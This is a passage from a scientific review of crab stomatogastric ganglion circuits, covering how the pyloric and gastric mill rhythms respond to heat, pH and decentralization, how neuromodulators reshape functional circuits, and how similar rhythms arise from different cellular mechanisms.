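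Even in undisturbed ganglia, only about 80 per cent of the 20-second pieces of recording were regular. Damage probably accounts for some of the irregular activity, because regular activity was less common when the experimenter had put an electrode into a cell. In the regular pieces from 346 undisturbed ganglia, every measure of the rhythm varied more between animals than within them. This included LP's phases, although *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* had found about as much variation in phase within one crab as between crabs. Using 20-second pieces may have averaged out some of the variation from cycle to cycle. Either way, circuits that normally behave alike differ slightly even before anyone disturbs them.

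### Acid, alkali and potassium

The map allowed Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues to compare heat with changes in acidity and potassium. Extra potassium outside the cells raises potassium's reversal potential. At 11°C, multiplying the outside concentration by 2.5 shifts it by

$$\frac{RT}{F}\ln 2.5 \approx 24.5 \times 0.92 \approx 22\ \text{mV},$$

where $R$ is the gas constant, $T$ the absolute temperature and $F$ the charge of a mole of electrons. A reversal potential of −80 mV becomes about −58 mV, so open potassium channels no longer pull the voltage down as far. Acidity acts less directly, by changing how various channels work.

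| Disturbance | Animals | Could silence the circuit | Burst periods grew more variable before regular activity ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 61 | Yes | No |
| Acid (pH below 6.5) | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Alkali (pH above 9.5) | The same 6 | No | No |
| Potassium at 2.5 times normal | 20 | Yes | Yes |

The circuits failed in some similar ways. In about 2,000 changes of state, none went directly from regular activity to silence. LP often weakened early, skipping bursts or firing only one spike, while PD continued normally. In alkaline solution, every departure from regular activity began this way. The researchers suggest that LP may be a weak point because the circuit has only one LP neuron.

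The isolated pacemaker also fails differently under different disturbances. As the pH becomes more extreme, it goes from bursting to steady firing and then to silence. As it is heated, it goes from strong bursts to weak ones and then to silence. A pacemaker's tolerance of extreme pH predicts its tolerance of heat only moderately well, so ranking crabs by how well they withstand one disturbance could give a different order from ranking them by the other.

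Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024) combined two disturbances in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, warming ganglia in 2°C steps from 11°C in normal, acid or alkaline solution. The rhythm crashed at lower temperatures in extreme acid or alkali, even though its frequency and phases differed little between the three solutions until it was close to crashing.

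### Taking the modulators away

Decentralization is also a perturbation, but an imprecise one, because it removes an unknown mixture of modulators that may differ between crabs. In experiments by Hamood and colleagues, it slowed the average rhythm to 0.52 cycles per second, and ganglia that had been fast tended to remain among the faster ones (a correlation of 0.41). LP's starting phase was almost unrelated to frequency before decentralization but strongly correlated with it afterward (0.83), with LP starting earlier in the cycle in slower rhythms.

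Among the 141 decentralized preparations on the map, the probability of regular activity fell by 31 percentage points. The regular rhythms that remained were slow and occupied a smaller part of the map than before. A disturbance can therefore make working circuits look either more or less alike.

In 2018, Sara Haddad and Marder heated decentralized ganglia. Without its modulators, the pyloric rhythm broke down more easily as the temperature rose. Adding some modulators to the dish could restore its stability, but serotonin made the rhythm less stable.

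Researchers disagree about whether a ganglion can recover without regaining its modulators. More-Potdar and Golowasch (2023), in *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness*, followed 30 decentralized preparations and 25 intact ones for a day. At each of four times, they tested the preparations at eight temperatures from 9 to 30°C. The table shows the average frequencies at 12°C, in cycles per second.

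| Preparations | Start | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.34 | 1.27 | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| Decentralized | 1.27 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

After a day, the decentralized rhythms were still only about half as fast as the intact ones, which had slowed by almost a third. The phases recovered better, and between 9 and 18°C most no longer differed significantly from those of the intact preparations.

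To measure robustness, More-Potdar and Golowasch calculated how much each phase varied across the eight temperatures. Thirty minutes after decentralization, all three phases varied more than in the intact preparations. After 24 hours, this difference was no longer significant for the phases at which PD and LP stopped, but it remained significant for the phase at which LP started. The decentralized preparations did improve, but some of the convergence occurred because phases in the intact preparations became more variable over the day, though this trend was mostly not statistically significant. The 24-hour comparison therefore overstates how close the decentralized preparations came to their original condition.

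Hamood and colleagues had found no such recovery. They recorded continuously from 19 decentralized ganglia for six days, and neither frequency nor phase returned to normal. They also showed that replacing the salt solution could speed up the rhythm for several hours, which someone recording only occasionally might mistake for recovery. The two groups disagree less about frequency than it seems, because the 0.48 cycles per second that More-Potdar and Golowasch called "partly recovered" is no faster than what Hamood and colleagues measured half an hour after decentralization. They do disagree about phase, and gaps in the recordings are unlikely to explain why, since More-Potdar and Golowasch also recorded continuously. One difference is that More-Potdar and Golowasch recirculated their salt solution, while Hamood and colleagues supplied it fresh. If the recovery is real, a single ganglion can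 produce similar phases with and without its modulators, presumably by changing its conductances.

### Rescuing a heated rhythm

Experimenters can sometimes trace a failure to a particular current. Städele, Heigele and Stein (2015), in *Neuromodulation to the Rescue*, warmed the STG while keeping the other ganglia cool. They stimulated the projection neuron MCN1 just strongly enough to start a gastric mill rhythm at 10°C. At 13°C the rhythm failed in all ten preparations, and returned when they cooled the ganglion. The pyloric rhythm, in the same ganglion, continued normally.

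They suspected that warming had increased the leak conductance of LG, one of the two neurons at the core of the gastric mill rhythm. To test this, they used a dynamic clamp to add an artificial leak to LG at the lower temperature, and the rhythm stopped. Subtracting the extra leak at the higher temperature restored the rhythm. These two tests are much stronger evidence than the crash alone, because they reproduce the failure and reverse it by changing one current.

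MCN1 can have the same effect naturally, because its peptide CabTRP Ia activates a current in LG that offsets the leak. With the weakest effective stimulation of MCN1, LG stopped bursting at 12.7°C on average. At 175 per cent of that stimulation rate, it stopped at 15.9°C.

In *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* (Städele and Stein, 2022), warming the other ganglia along with the STG restored the gastric mill rhythm and made MCN1 more active. The same circuit therefore looks fragile or robust depending on how much of the nervous system the experimenter heats. Städele and Stein also found that near the crash temperature, both rhythms were still regular in every animal, but the gastric mill period was still a whole number of pyloric cycles in only some of them. Examining either rhythm alone would not have revealed this difference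 between animals.

### Circuits that differ in a known way

Nobody knows all the differences between natural ganglia that a perturbation might expose. Morozova, Newstein and colleagues (2022), in *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, built circuits in which they controlled the main difference. They blocked the natural synapses of pairs of GM neurons with drugs, then used a dynamic clamp to make the two neurons inhibit each other and to give each an artificial H current. The neurons then took turns bursting.

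Such a pair can alternate in two ways. A neuron inhibits its partner only while its own voltage is above a level called the synaptic threshold. In *release*, the active neuron's voltage sinks below the threshold, so the inhibition ends and the partner can fire. In *escape*, the silent neuron's voltage climbs above the threshold despite the inhibition, and it shuts off the active one. A threshold near the top of the voltage wave produces release, and one near the bottom produces escape. The researchers measured its position with the quotient

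$$\text{ERQ} = \frac{\bar V - V_{th}}{\bar V},$$

where $\bar V$ is the average voltage and $V_{th}$ the threshold. If the average is −45 mV, a threshold of −38 mV gives 0.16 and a threshold of −50 mV gives −0.11. Values above about 0.105 meant release, values below about −0.038 meant escape, and those in between meant a mixture.

For some settings of the synaptic and H conductances, the release and escape circuits did not differ significantly in features such as frequency and spikes per burst. Morozova and colleagues conclude that identifying the mechanism from undisturbed spiking is practically impossible. That is a little too strong for their own circuits, because each neuron's duty cycle, the share of the cycle in which it was active, was about 42 per cent in release and only 20 per cent in escape. But an experimenter studying a natural circuit would not know what duty cycle to expect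 from each mechanism.

The experimenters then warmed the circuits from 10 to 20°C. Because the H current and the synapses were artificial, the experimenters could also choose how temperature affected them.

| What changed with temperature | Release circuits | Escape circuits |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons' own properties only | 9 of 15 stopped; frequency rose | Frequency steady |
| Also the size of the artificial currents | More robust; frequency fell | Frequency steady |
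| Also the speed of the artificial currents | Kept going; frequency steady | Kept going; frequency rose sharply |

Release circuits were fragile in the first case because warming lowered the neurons' resting voltage and shrank their spikes. In these circuits, a neuron's voltage exceeds the high threshold mainly during spikes, so smaller spikes weakened the inhibition. Escape circuits usually survived, but they often crashed if one neuron was much less excitable than the other.

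A steady frequency during warming indicates escape in the first two rows and release in the third. An experimenter would therefore need to know how temperature affects the circuit's currents to infer the mechanism from the response to heat. Changing the H conductance is a better test. More H current speeds up an escape circuit by helping the silent neuron escape sooner, but slows a release circuit by prolonging the active neuron's burst. An artificial version of the modulatory current also distinguished the two, slowing release circuits from 0.29 to 0.22 cycles per second and leaving escape circuits at 0.24. At high temperature, it restored the alternation in all four release circuits where it was tested.

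Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, used models in which all the conductances could differ. They created 750 model neurons with randomly chosen conductances for seven types of channel and joined them in pairs with inhibitory synapses. About half of the 281,625 possible pairs could alternate properly with suitable synapses. They studied 7,690 of the resulting circuits, in which the two neurons burst almost exactly half a cycle apart but the period could be anywhere from 100 to 800 milliseconds. The circuits were therefore alike mainly in how they alternated.

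Onasch and Gjorgjieva raised or lowered one conductance in 15 steps and measured how close the phase difference stayed to its original value at each step. The average over all the steps gave a stability score, $\theta$. Raising and lowering each of the seven conductances produced 14 scores for a neuron. To estimate the effect of changing two conductances together, the researchers combined the scores for the separate changes:

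$$\theta_{1,2} \approx (\alpha\theta_1 + \beta\theta_2)^{\gamma},$$

with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ fitted to the simulations.

Certain combinations of conductances predicted how a circuit would respond to a particular change, even when its other conductances were unknown. Onasch and Gjorgjieva conclude that responses alone can expose hidden differences in the balance of conductances. Different sets of conductances can produce the same balance, so knowing the balance does not reveal the individual values. The full series of tests would also be hard to repeat on a living neuron, because it would require raising and lowering each conductance separately.

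### From a response back to the parameters

If two circuits respond differently to the same disturbance, and do so repeatably, something about them must differ. A similar response is much weaker evidence that they are the same, as cells A and B showed when the drug halved both of their conductances. Working out *which* parameters differ is harder still. In the notation of simulation-based inference, a normal recording $x$ and a recording $y$ from a heated ganglion together give

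$$p(\theta, q \mid x, y) \propto p(x \mid \theta)\,p(y \mid \theta, q)\,p(\theta, q),$$

if the random variation in the two recordings is independent. Here $\theta$ again stands for the conductances, and $q$ stands for their temperature sensitivities. The heated recording can rule out conductances that fit the normal one, but it also depends on the unknown $q$. Alonso and Marder's temperature model has 31 maximal conductances and 24 $Q_{10}$ values. Measuring those sensitivities separately, as Tang and colleagues did for some of LP's currents, makes the heated recording more informative about the conductances. A drug that blocks one known channel completely, and nothing else, avoids the problem because it adds no unknown sensitivities.

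The ways a circuit fails can also help eliminate models. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues propose rejecting any model of the pyloric circuit that, when disturbed, produces irregular activity unlike anything on their map. This would test models on far more than whether they produce a normal rhythm, although several sets of conductances might still pass.

The effect of a perturbation also depends on conditions such as temperature. In some of Alonso and Marder's models, removing a current had different effects at low and high temperatures. Two experimenters who blocked the same channel in the same circuit, one at 10°C and the other at 25°C, could therefore reach different conclusions about what that channel does.

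## Neuromodulation experiments in which one wiring diagram gives several circuits

A crab's temperature depends on the sea, but the crab changes other conditions in its ganglion by releasing neuromodulators. More than 20 substances modulate the STG of *Cancer borealis*, and every neuron and synapse in it responds to at least one of them (Gutierrez and Marder, 2014, *Modulation of a Single Neuron Has State-Dependent Actions on Circuit Dynamics*).

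A *functional circuit* is the set of neurons and connections that produce a given activity in a given state. Experiments published between 1989 and 1991 showed that modulatory and sensory inputs can move neurons into or out of a functional circuit without changing the wiring diagram.

### From receptor to rhythm

A modulator acts on a neuron only if the cell has a receptor for it, a protein that the modulator binds to. Many receptors for fast transmitters are ion channels and open within milliseconds. Peptides, and amines such as dopamine, mostly bind to receptors that start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. Those reactions alter ion channels or the amount of transmitter the cell releases at its synapses. The reactions take time to start and to fade, so the effects are slower and can outlast the modulator.

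A neuron's firing pattern affects which substances it releases. Svensson and colleagues explain that small transmitters sit in vesicles at the synapse and are released even when the neuron fires slowly. Peptides sit in larger vesicles farther away, and their release usually requires fast firing or bursts. A projection neuron such as MCN1, which contains both, may therefore release a different mixture when it fires faster.

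The peptide proctolin makes the LP and IC neurons fire long, rapid bursts. *Proctolin activates an inward current* traces this to a current that sodium carries at least in part. The current is the modulator-activated inward current from the measurements on crabs, and in a simplified form it is

$$I = g\,a(V)\,(V - E), \qquad a(V) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V - V_{1/2})/k}},$$

where a negative $I$ means that current flows into the cell. $V_{1/2}$ is the voltage at which half the channels are open, and $k$ sets how steeply they open around it. The reversal potential $E$ is about 0 mV. The table uses invented but realistic values for the rest: $g$ = 100 nanosiemens, $V_{1/2}$ = −55 mV and $k$ = 5 mV.

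| Voltage | Channels open | Distance from reversal | Inward current |
|---|---|---|---|
| −80 mV | 0.7% | 80 mV | 0.05 nA |
| −60 mV | 27% | 60 mV | 1.6 nA |
| −45 mV | 88% | 45 mV | 4.0 nA |
| −20 mV | 99.9% | 20 mV | 2.0 nA |

The current that proctolin activates is largest close to the voltage at which the cell starts to fire. At very negative voltages almost none of its channels are open, and near 0 mV the driving force is small. Proctolin therefore strongly depolarizes a neuron that is already near firing but has little effect on one that its neighbours are strongly inhibiting, so it can strengthen LP's bursts without making LP fire between them.

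Proctolin also changes synapses. *Peptide Neuromodulation of Synaptic Dynamics in an Oscillatory Network* reports that it strengthens the synapse from LP to PD and changes the shape of LP's voltage wave, which strengthens LP's output further. Proctolin made the pyloric period vary less from cycle to cycle, but only while this synapse was working. Dynamic-clamp experiments confirmed that the change in the synapse was responsible, so proctolin's effect on ion channels alone would not explain the steadier rhythm.

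### One current, several rhythms

In 2000 Marder's laboratory compared proctolin with four other peptides and with pilocarpine, a drug that mimics one action of acetylcholine. The other peptides included CabTRP Ia, crustacean cardioactive peptide (CCAP) and red pigment-concentrating hormone (RPCH). All six substances excited LP. Under voltage clamp, each produced an inward current that was largest at about the same voltage. Lowering the calcium outside the cell changed the voltage dependence of all six currents in the same way.

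If two peptides open the same channels, a dose of one that opens nearly all of them should leave the other with little further effect. The laboratory confirmed this for proctolin and CabTRP Ia. In a near-saturating dose of either peptide, a puff of the other had almost no effect on LP. By itself, this test can't distinguish shared channels from a shared limiting step in the reactions that open them. Together with the matching voltage dependence, though, it is good evidence that the modulators activate the same current.

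Even so, the peptides produce different rhythms, largely because each peptide has receptors on a different set of neurons. LP responded to all six substances, but VD did not respond to CCAP or RPCH. Responses also varied among unidentified STG neurons that the laboratory grew separately in dishes, with 13 of 51 responding to proctolin and 44 of 88 to CabTRP Ia.

Swensen and Marder (2001) tested whether the distribution of receptors could explain the difference between the proctolin and CCAP rhythms. Proctolin acts on the PD and PY neurons, and CCAP does not. They applied CCAP to the ganglion and used a dynamic clamp to inject an artificial version of the current that proctolin activates into PD and PY. The resulting rhythm was statistically similar to the proctolin rhythm. This is persuasive because they added only the current that should be missing if receptor distribution explains the difference.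 However, the tests showed only that there was no clear difference between the rhythms, so small differences could remain.

*Modulation by neuropeptides with overlapping targets* compares proctolin, CCAP and RPCH in crab ganglia that had lost their natural modulators. Proctolin acts on all four neuron types in the core pyloric circuit, while CCAP and RPCH both act on the same two. None of the three restored the original frequency. The researchers could distinguish the proctolin rhythms as a group from the others, but not the CCAP rhythms from the RPCH rhythms, as expected from their shared targets. Because crabs differed, the groups overlapped so much that one crab's rhythm did not reliably indicate which peptide had been applied.

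Two modulators can also have different effects when they open the same channels in the same neuron. *Convergent neuromodulation onto a network neuron can have divergent effects* uses a mathematical model of the gastric mill circuit to compare a peptide released by MCN1 with CCAP, which reaches the ganglion as a hormone. Both activate the shared current in LG. When LG fires, it inhibits transmitter release from MCN1, so the conductance that MCN1 controls rises and falls in every cycle, while the conductance that CCAP controls stays constant. As a result, one modulator mainly changes how long LG fires and the other mainly how long it stays silent.

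The same dose of proctolin may also affect slow and fast rhythms differently. In *Frequency-Dependent Action of Neuromodulation*, the proctolin current in LP was larger when the voltage was rising than when it was falling, and its size depended on how fast the voltage rose.

### Four experiments on changing membership

Four experiments undermined the assumption, widespread among researchers in the 1980s, that each central pattern generator was a fixed group of neurons. Three of them involve networks outside the pyloric and gastric mill circuits. The cardiac sac network drives the large front chamber of the stomach with slow, irregular bursts, and the oesophageal network drives the tube that leads into it.

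In 1989, Scott Hooper and Maurice Moulins described a neuron that switched from one network to another. The neuron, VD, normally bursts with the pyloric rhythm. When they stimulated a sensory pathway in a spiny lobster, VD stopped firing with that rhythm and began firing with the cardiac sac network. The stimulation had suppressed VD's own ability to produce bursts, so it followed input from the cardiac sac network instead. The pyloric rhythm continued without VD.

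A peptide can also join two networks. Dickinson, Mecsas and Marder (1990), in *Neuropeptide fusion of two motor-pattern generator circuits*, applied the peptide RPCH to the nervous system of a spiny lobster while recording the cardiac sac and gastric mill rhythms, which are normally separate. With RPCH, the neurons of both networks fired together in a single rhythm that differed from both of the original ones. Synapses from the cardiac sac network to gastric mill neurons already existed, but they were too weak to link the two rhythms until RPCH strengthened them.

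Marder's laboratory then reported in 1991 that many motor neurons in *Cancer borealis* belong to two networks, firing in time with both the pyloric and the gastric mill rhythm. The laboratory had identified each neuron by the muscles it served. Some neurons classed as pyloric could fire in gastric mill time, and every gastric mill motor neuron except the dorsal gastric (DG) neuron could fire in pyloric time. The labels "pyloric" and "gastric mill" therefore describe what a neuron does in some conditions, and an experimenter who records in only one condition may put it in the wrong group.

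A neuron that fires in time with a rhythm may help produce it or may only be following other neurons. The traditional test, described in a 2005 review by Marder and colleagues, is to disturb the neuron and see whether the whole rhythm shifts. Marder's laboratory applied this test to the VD and LG neurons in 1994 and found that disturbing them could shift the rhythm they were firing with at the time, so they were active members of more than one circuit.

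The last of the four experiments produced a rhythm from neurons that normally belong to different networks. Meyrand, Simmers and Moulins (1991), in *Construction of a pattern-generating circuit with neurons of different networks*, studied the PS neurons, a pair of modulatory cells in the European lobster. These cells have synapses in the oesophageal, gastric mill and pyloric networks. They can generate their own bursts but are usually silent in an isolated nervous system. When the experimenters made a PS neuron fire rhythmically, certain neurons from all three networks left their usual networks and joined a new rhythm unlike any of the original three.

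*Dynamic Construction of a Neural-Network from Multiple Pattern Generators* (Meyrand and others, 1994) connects the new rhythm to swallowing. PS also excites the motor neurons that open a valve between the oesophagus and the stomach, and sensory receptors in this valve can start PS bursting. To swallow, an animal would need to open the valve while coordinating the muscles on either side of it. The researchers call the pattern "swallowing-like", which is appropriate because they recorded it from a nervous system in a dish.

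They also conclude that a network may not exist until the nervous system assembles it for a behaviour that requires it. This is true of the group of neurons as a whole, but the PS cells and their connections already existed, and PS supplied the new rhythm. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that neurons can leave their usual circuits than that the recruited neurons help generate the rhythm they join.

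### A hub neuron between two oscillators

It is hard to tell from a recording which change made a neuron switch. In 2013, Gabrielle Gutierrez, Timothy O'Leary and Marder addressed this with the five-neuron model that Bittner and colleagues later used to demonstrate their method. Two fast neurons inhibit each other and take turns firing, and two slow neurons do the same. The fifth neuron, the hub, sits between the pairs, and its own frequency is intermediate. Gap junctions connect the hub to one neuron in each pair, and the other neuron in each pair inhibits the hub.

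The model's published code, *Competing oscillator 5-cell circuit and Parameterscape plotting*, lets a user vary the strengths of electrical coupling and inhibitory synapses and see which neurons fire together. The hub neuron can join the fast pair or the slow pair, and more than one kind of synaptic change can make it switch, so the switch is degenerate as well as the rhythm. An experimenter who sees a neuron change networks can't tell from that alone whether a modulator strengthened the neuron's electrical coupling, weakened the inhibition it receives, or altered the inhibition within one of the pairs.

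Gutierrez and Marder then kept the synapses fixed and varied the hub's own channels. They simulated 3,600 versions of the neuron, using 15 values each of calcium and potassium conductance and 16 of H conductance. Starting from the versions with roughly the right frequency, they searched nearby conductance values and collected 143 hubs that oscillated within 0.01 of 0.57 cycles per second. The hubs were otherwise quite different. For instance, their duty cycles ranged from 4 to 53 per cent.

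The researchers put each of these neurons into the same circuit with two sets of synaptic strengths:

| | Strong inhibition, weak coupling | Weak inhibition, strong coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory synapses onto the hub | 6 nS | 2 nS |
| Electrical coupling to the hub | 2 nS | 6 nS |
| Result with different hubs | Almost always, the hub fires with the slow pair and the fast pair keeps its own rhythm | The hub joins the slow pair, joins the fast pair, brings one slow neuron into the fast rhythm or unites all five; some circuits are irregular |

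A modulator that changed the hub's channels would hardly affect the pattern with the synapses in the first column, but it could reorganize the whole circuit with those in the second. Coupling strength alone doesn't explain the difference. When Gutierrez and Marder started from the first column and reduced the coupling to 0.5 nanosiemens, different hubs again produced a variety of patterns.

One pair of hubs shows how the hub's channels can matter so much. In isolation their frequencies differed by only 1.5 per cent, but one had a calcium conductance of 45 nanosiemens and the other 10. The researchers placed each in a circuit with inhibition and electrical coupling both at 3 nanosiemens. The high-calcium hub produced long, large bursts, which pulled its two electrically coupled neighbours into the same rhythm. The remaining slow neuron then received inhibition too often to rebound, and it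 fell silent. The low-calcium hub's bursts barely crossed the firing threshold, and inhibition suppressed every second burst, leaving the hub in the slow rhythm.

"Hardly at all" refers here to changes in the class of pattern. Gutierrez and Marder classified patterns by which neurons had frequencies within 0.05 cycles per second of each other, so two circuits in the same class could run at different speeds. All 143 hubs also had the same frequency in isolation, whereas a real modulator often changes a neuron's frequency. The model therefore doesn't show whether the first circuit would withstand that change too.

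Gutierrez and Marder argue that a wiring diagram adequately describes the circuit in the insensitive state but not in the sensitive one. But both states have the same wiring diagram, so a researcher can't tell from the diagram alone which state the circuit is in. The researcher also needs to know the synaptic strengths, which modulators can change.

### LPG gains a second rhythm

Recent experiments on the crab *Cancer borealis* have followed a switch in a living circuit in similar detail. The crab has two lateral posterior gastric (LPG) neurons, which despite their name normally burst only with the pyloric rhythm, because gap junctions connect them to the pacemaker. When the projection neuron MCN5 releases the peptide Gly1-SIFamide, the LPG neurons alternate between short pyloric bursts and much longer bursts in time with the gastric mill rhythm.

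In *Neuronal Switching between Single- and Dual-Network Activity*, Fahoum and Blitz (2021) asked whether the slow bursts came from other neurons or from LPG itself. To imitate MCN5, they added its peptide to the dish, but the peptide alone excited LP, which inhibits LPG. MCN5 also releases glutamate, which silences LP. To reproduce this silencing, the researchers killed LP by filling it with a dye and shining light on it.

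They then used a drug to block much of the chemical inhibition in the ganglion and injected current into the PD neurons to stop the pacemaker. LPG lost its pyloric bursts but kept producing slow ones, and injecting current into LPG changed the timing of the slow bursts, as expected if LPG generates them itself. The peptide had therefore given LPG a slow rhythm of its own, while its fast rhythm still came from its neighbours. In Hooper and Moulins's experiment, by contrast, VD changed networks because it lost its ability to burst.

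Fahoum and Blitz suggested that a neuron recruited in this way could help generate the second rhythm. Later work from the same laboratory only partly supports this. When the researchers killed the LPG neurons, the other gastric mill neurons changed their firing rates but kept their rhythm and coordination.

LPG's effect on the *pyloric* rhythm is clearer. Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz (2024), in *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, sorted pyloric cycles by which gastric mill neurons were active during each cycle. Cycles were shorter than baseline during LPG's slow bursts and longer during IC's. Because LG often fired with IC, the researchers silenced each with injected current. LG helped IC burst, but only IC's bursts were necessary for the longer cycles.

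They then killed both LPG neurons. The short cycles disappeared, as expected if LPG's bursts excite the pacemaker through the gap junctions. The long cycles disappeared too, although IC fired as fast as before and its bursts lasted as long. IC therefore probably slows the pacemaker indirectly, by inhibiting LPG. This is not certain, because killing a coupled neuron also changes the electrical load on the pacemaker, which might change how it responds to IC. The team excluded two of the 11 preparations from this comparison because they did not have both effects to begin with, so the result applies only to preparations that do.

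### Blood from fed and unfed crabs

In most of these experiments, the ganglion sat in a salt solution with at most one added peptide. In a living crab, many hormones act on the ganglion at once, in proportions that change after a meal. Fickling and colleagues compared the effect of Gly1-SIFamide in salt solution with its effect in blood from crabs that had eaten an hour before and in blood from crabs that had not eaten for at least a day.

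The researchers cut the ganglion's connections to the rest of the nervous system and bathed it in the test solution for 15 minutes at a time. They used a low dose of the peptide, 1 micromolar, so that its effect could become either stronger or weaker. They classified each 200-second stretch of activity, with the help of a clustering algorithm, as a gastric mill rhythm, an irregular version of it, or no gastric mill rhythm.

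In salt solution, the low dose of the peptide started a gastric mill rhythm only occasionally. It did so more often in blood from unfed crabs, and more often still in blood from fed ones. Blood without the added peptide never started the rhythm. The neurons did nothing in blood that they had not done in salt solution, so the hormones appear to have made the peptide more effective without creating a new circuit.

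A higher dose of the peptide acted much like blood. At 10 micromolar in salt solution, the peptide started the rhythm about as often as it did at 1 micromolar in blood from unfed animals. Both treatments also made later applications of the peptide less effective, whereas 1 micromolar in salt solution did not. The team used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to look for extra Gly1-SIFamide in the blood, but found neither it nor any related peptide. Something else in the blood was probably responsible, but the researchers have not identified it. Blood from fed animals might contain more of a hormone that helps the peptide or less of one that opposes it.

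The ganglion also warmed by up to 3°C during the incubations. The same amount of warming stopped the gastric mill rhythm in all ten of Städele, Heigele and Stein's preparations when MCN1 was driving it only weakly. All the solutions warmed this way, so warming probably doesn't explain the difference between fed and unfed blood, but it may have made the rhythm less common overall.

The effect of blood also depends on which functional circuit is active. In an earlier study, the researchers triggered a different version of the gastric mill rhythm by stimulating sensory neurons, with the rest of the nervous system still attached. Only blood from fed crabs influenced that rhythm, whereas blood from both fed and unfed crabs influenced the rhythm with Gly1-SIFamide.

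### What the wiring diagram still constrains

A modulator can strengthen or weaken only connections that already exist. The PS neurons could recruit members of three networks because they already had synapses in all three. RPCH could fuse two rhythms because synapses already linked the circuits that produce them. Gnanabharathi and colleagues also used the diagram to decide where to look for an indirect route from IC to the pacemaker, and which neuron to remove to test it.

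This makes the diagram most useful for ruling explanations out, provided it is complete. A synapse that is very weak in one state may be missing from a diagram drawn in that state but become important in another. For *Cancer borealis*, researchers have reduced this risk by mapping the connections under several modulatory conditions. The diagram also has to show which way current flows most easily through each gap junction. In simulations of the five-neuron circuit, some kinds of one-way coupling prevented the hub from switching between rhythms, even though several synaptic routes remained.

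The wiring also limits how many patterns a circuit can produce, although it's hard to say by how much. Five neurons can form groups in 52 ways, but Gutierrez and Marder describe only four regular groupings across their 143 hubs and two sets of synapses. Some of that restriction comes from the connections and some from the other four neurons, whose channels never changed.

The connections from neurons to muscles impose a firmer limit. Modulators can change when a motor neuron fires and which other neurons fire with it, but its axon still goes to the same muscles. VD, for example, drives the same muscles whether it joins the pyloric, gastric mill or cardiac sac rhythm.

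## Whether different circuits respond alike to the same modulator

Many modulators have similar effects from one crab to the next, even though the cells and synapses they act on can differ severalfold between crabs. In decentralized ganglia, for instance, proctolin, CCAP and RPCH each restored the relative timing of the pyloric neurons, according to *Modulation by neuropeptides with overlapping targets*. The effects might have been expected to vary, because the same modulator can change different cells by different amounts. Of the two imaginary cells whose calcium and H conductances add up to 100, one has 80 and 20 and the other has 20 and 80. A modulator that doubled the H conductance would raise the first cell's total to 120 and the second's to 180.

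A 2007 conference poster, *Does reliable neuromodulation require that neuronal network parameters are tightly regulated?*, raised this problem. Later experiments partly answer it, suggesting that modulators have less consistent effects in individual circuits than on average, and that some modulators reduce the differences between crabs.

### One chewing rhythm from two mechanisms

In 2007 Saideman, Blitz and Nusbaum reported that either stimulating the projection neuron MCN1 or adding the peptide CabPK (*Cancer borealis* pyrokinin) to the dish can make the crab's ganglion produce the same gastric mill rhythm. MCN1 does not contain CabPK. Other ways of starting the rhythm produce recognizably different patterns, but the patterns from these two matched in their period, in how long the teeth spent moving forward (protraction) and back (retraction), in the firing rates of all the neurons measured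 and in most of the phases. Both methods also left the same two motor neurons inactive.

Rodriguez (2014), in *Distinct Circuit States Enable State-dependent Flexibility in a Rhythm Generating Network*, worked out how the mechanisms differ. In both rhythms, LG fires during protraction and Int1 fires during retraction. Before either rhythm starts, Int1 is active and LG is silent. Something must therefore help LG fire despite Int1's inhibition, and that help must fade for LG to stop firing.

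With MCN1, the modulator-activated current helps LG fire. This current builds up in LG as MCN1 releases CabTRP Ia. LG's burst then inhibits MCN1's terminals in the ganglion, so they release less peptide and the current decays until LG stops firing.

LG has no such control over CabPK, because CabPK's concentration in the dish stays constant. CabPK also turns on the modulator-activated current, but here that current only keeps LG somewhat depolarized. A second inward current, which Rodriguez calls a transient low-threshold current, turns on and off and helps LG burst. Its channels open at fairly low voltages and then slowly inactivate, meaning they stop conducting even at voltages that would otherwise open them. They recover only after the voltage has been low for a while. Int1's inhibition lowers LG's voltage and lets them recover. When AB briefly silences Int1, LG rebounds, the current switches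 on, and LG bursts until the channels inactivate again.

| | MCN1 stimulation | CabPK in the dish |
|---|---|---|
| Current that rises and falls in LG | Modulator-activated current | Transient low-threshold current |
| Why it falls | LG inhibits MCN1's terminals | The channels inactivate |
| Why it can rise again | The terminals release more peptide | Int1's inhibition lets the channels recover |
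| AB's inhibition of Int1 | Affects the period, but the rhythm continues without it | Necessary |

Rodriguez used the dynamic clamp to test the CabPK mechanism. Cancelling either of the two CabPK currents in LG, by injecting a negative version of its conductance, suppressed the rhythm. When Rodriguez instead gave LG artificial versions of both currents and of its synaptic inhibition, it burst much as it does during the real CabPK rhythm. Both currents are therefore necessary for the rhythm, and together with inhibition they are enough to explain LG's bursts.

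Whether a living crab uses this mechanism is less certain. Two or three projection neurons contain CabPK, but their axons share a nerve with those of nearly all the other projection neurons, so Rodriguez could not stimulate them alone. These neurons may release other transmitters along with CabPK, and LG might regulate that release as it regulates MCN1's.

### A hormone separates the rhythms and a sensory neuron does not

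Powell, Marder and Nusbaum (2021), in *Perturbation-specific responses by two neural circuits generating similar activity patterns*, compared how the two rhythms respond to the hormone CCAP and to the gastropyloric receptor (GPR), a sensory neuron that responds to stretch in the stomach muscles. An earlier version of the work, *Degenerate circuits use distinct mechanisms to respond similarly to the same perturbation*, gives the direction of each effect:

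| Influence | MCN1 rhythm | CabPK rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| CCAP | Longer protraction | Shorter retraction, so a faster rhythm |
| GPR, stimulated during retraction | Longer retraction | Longer retraction |

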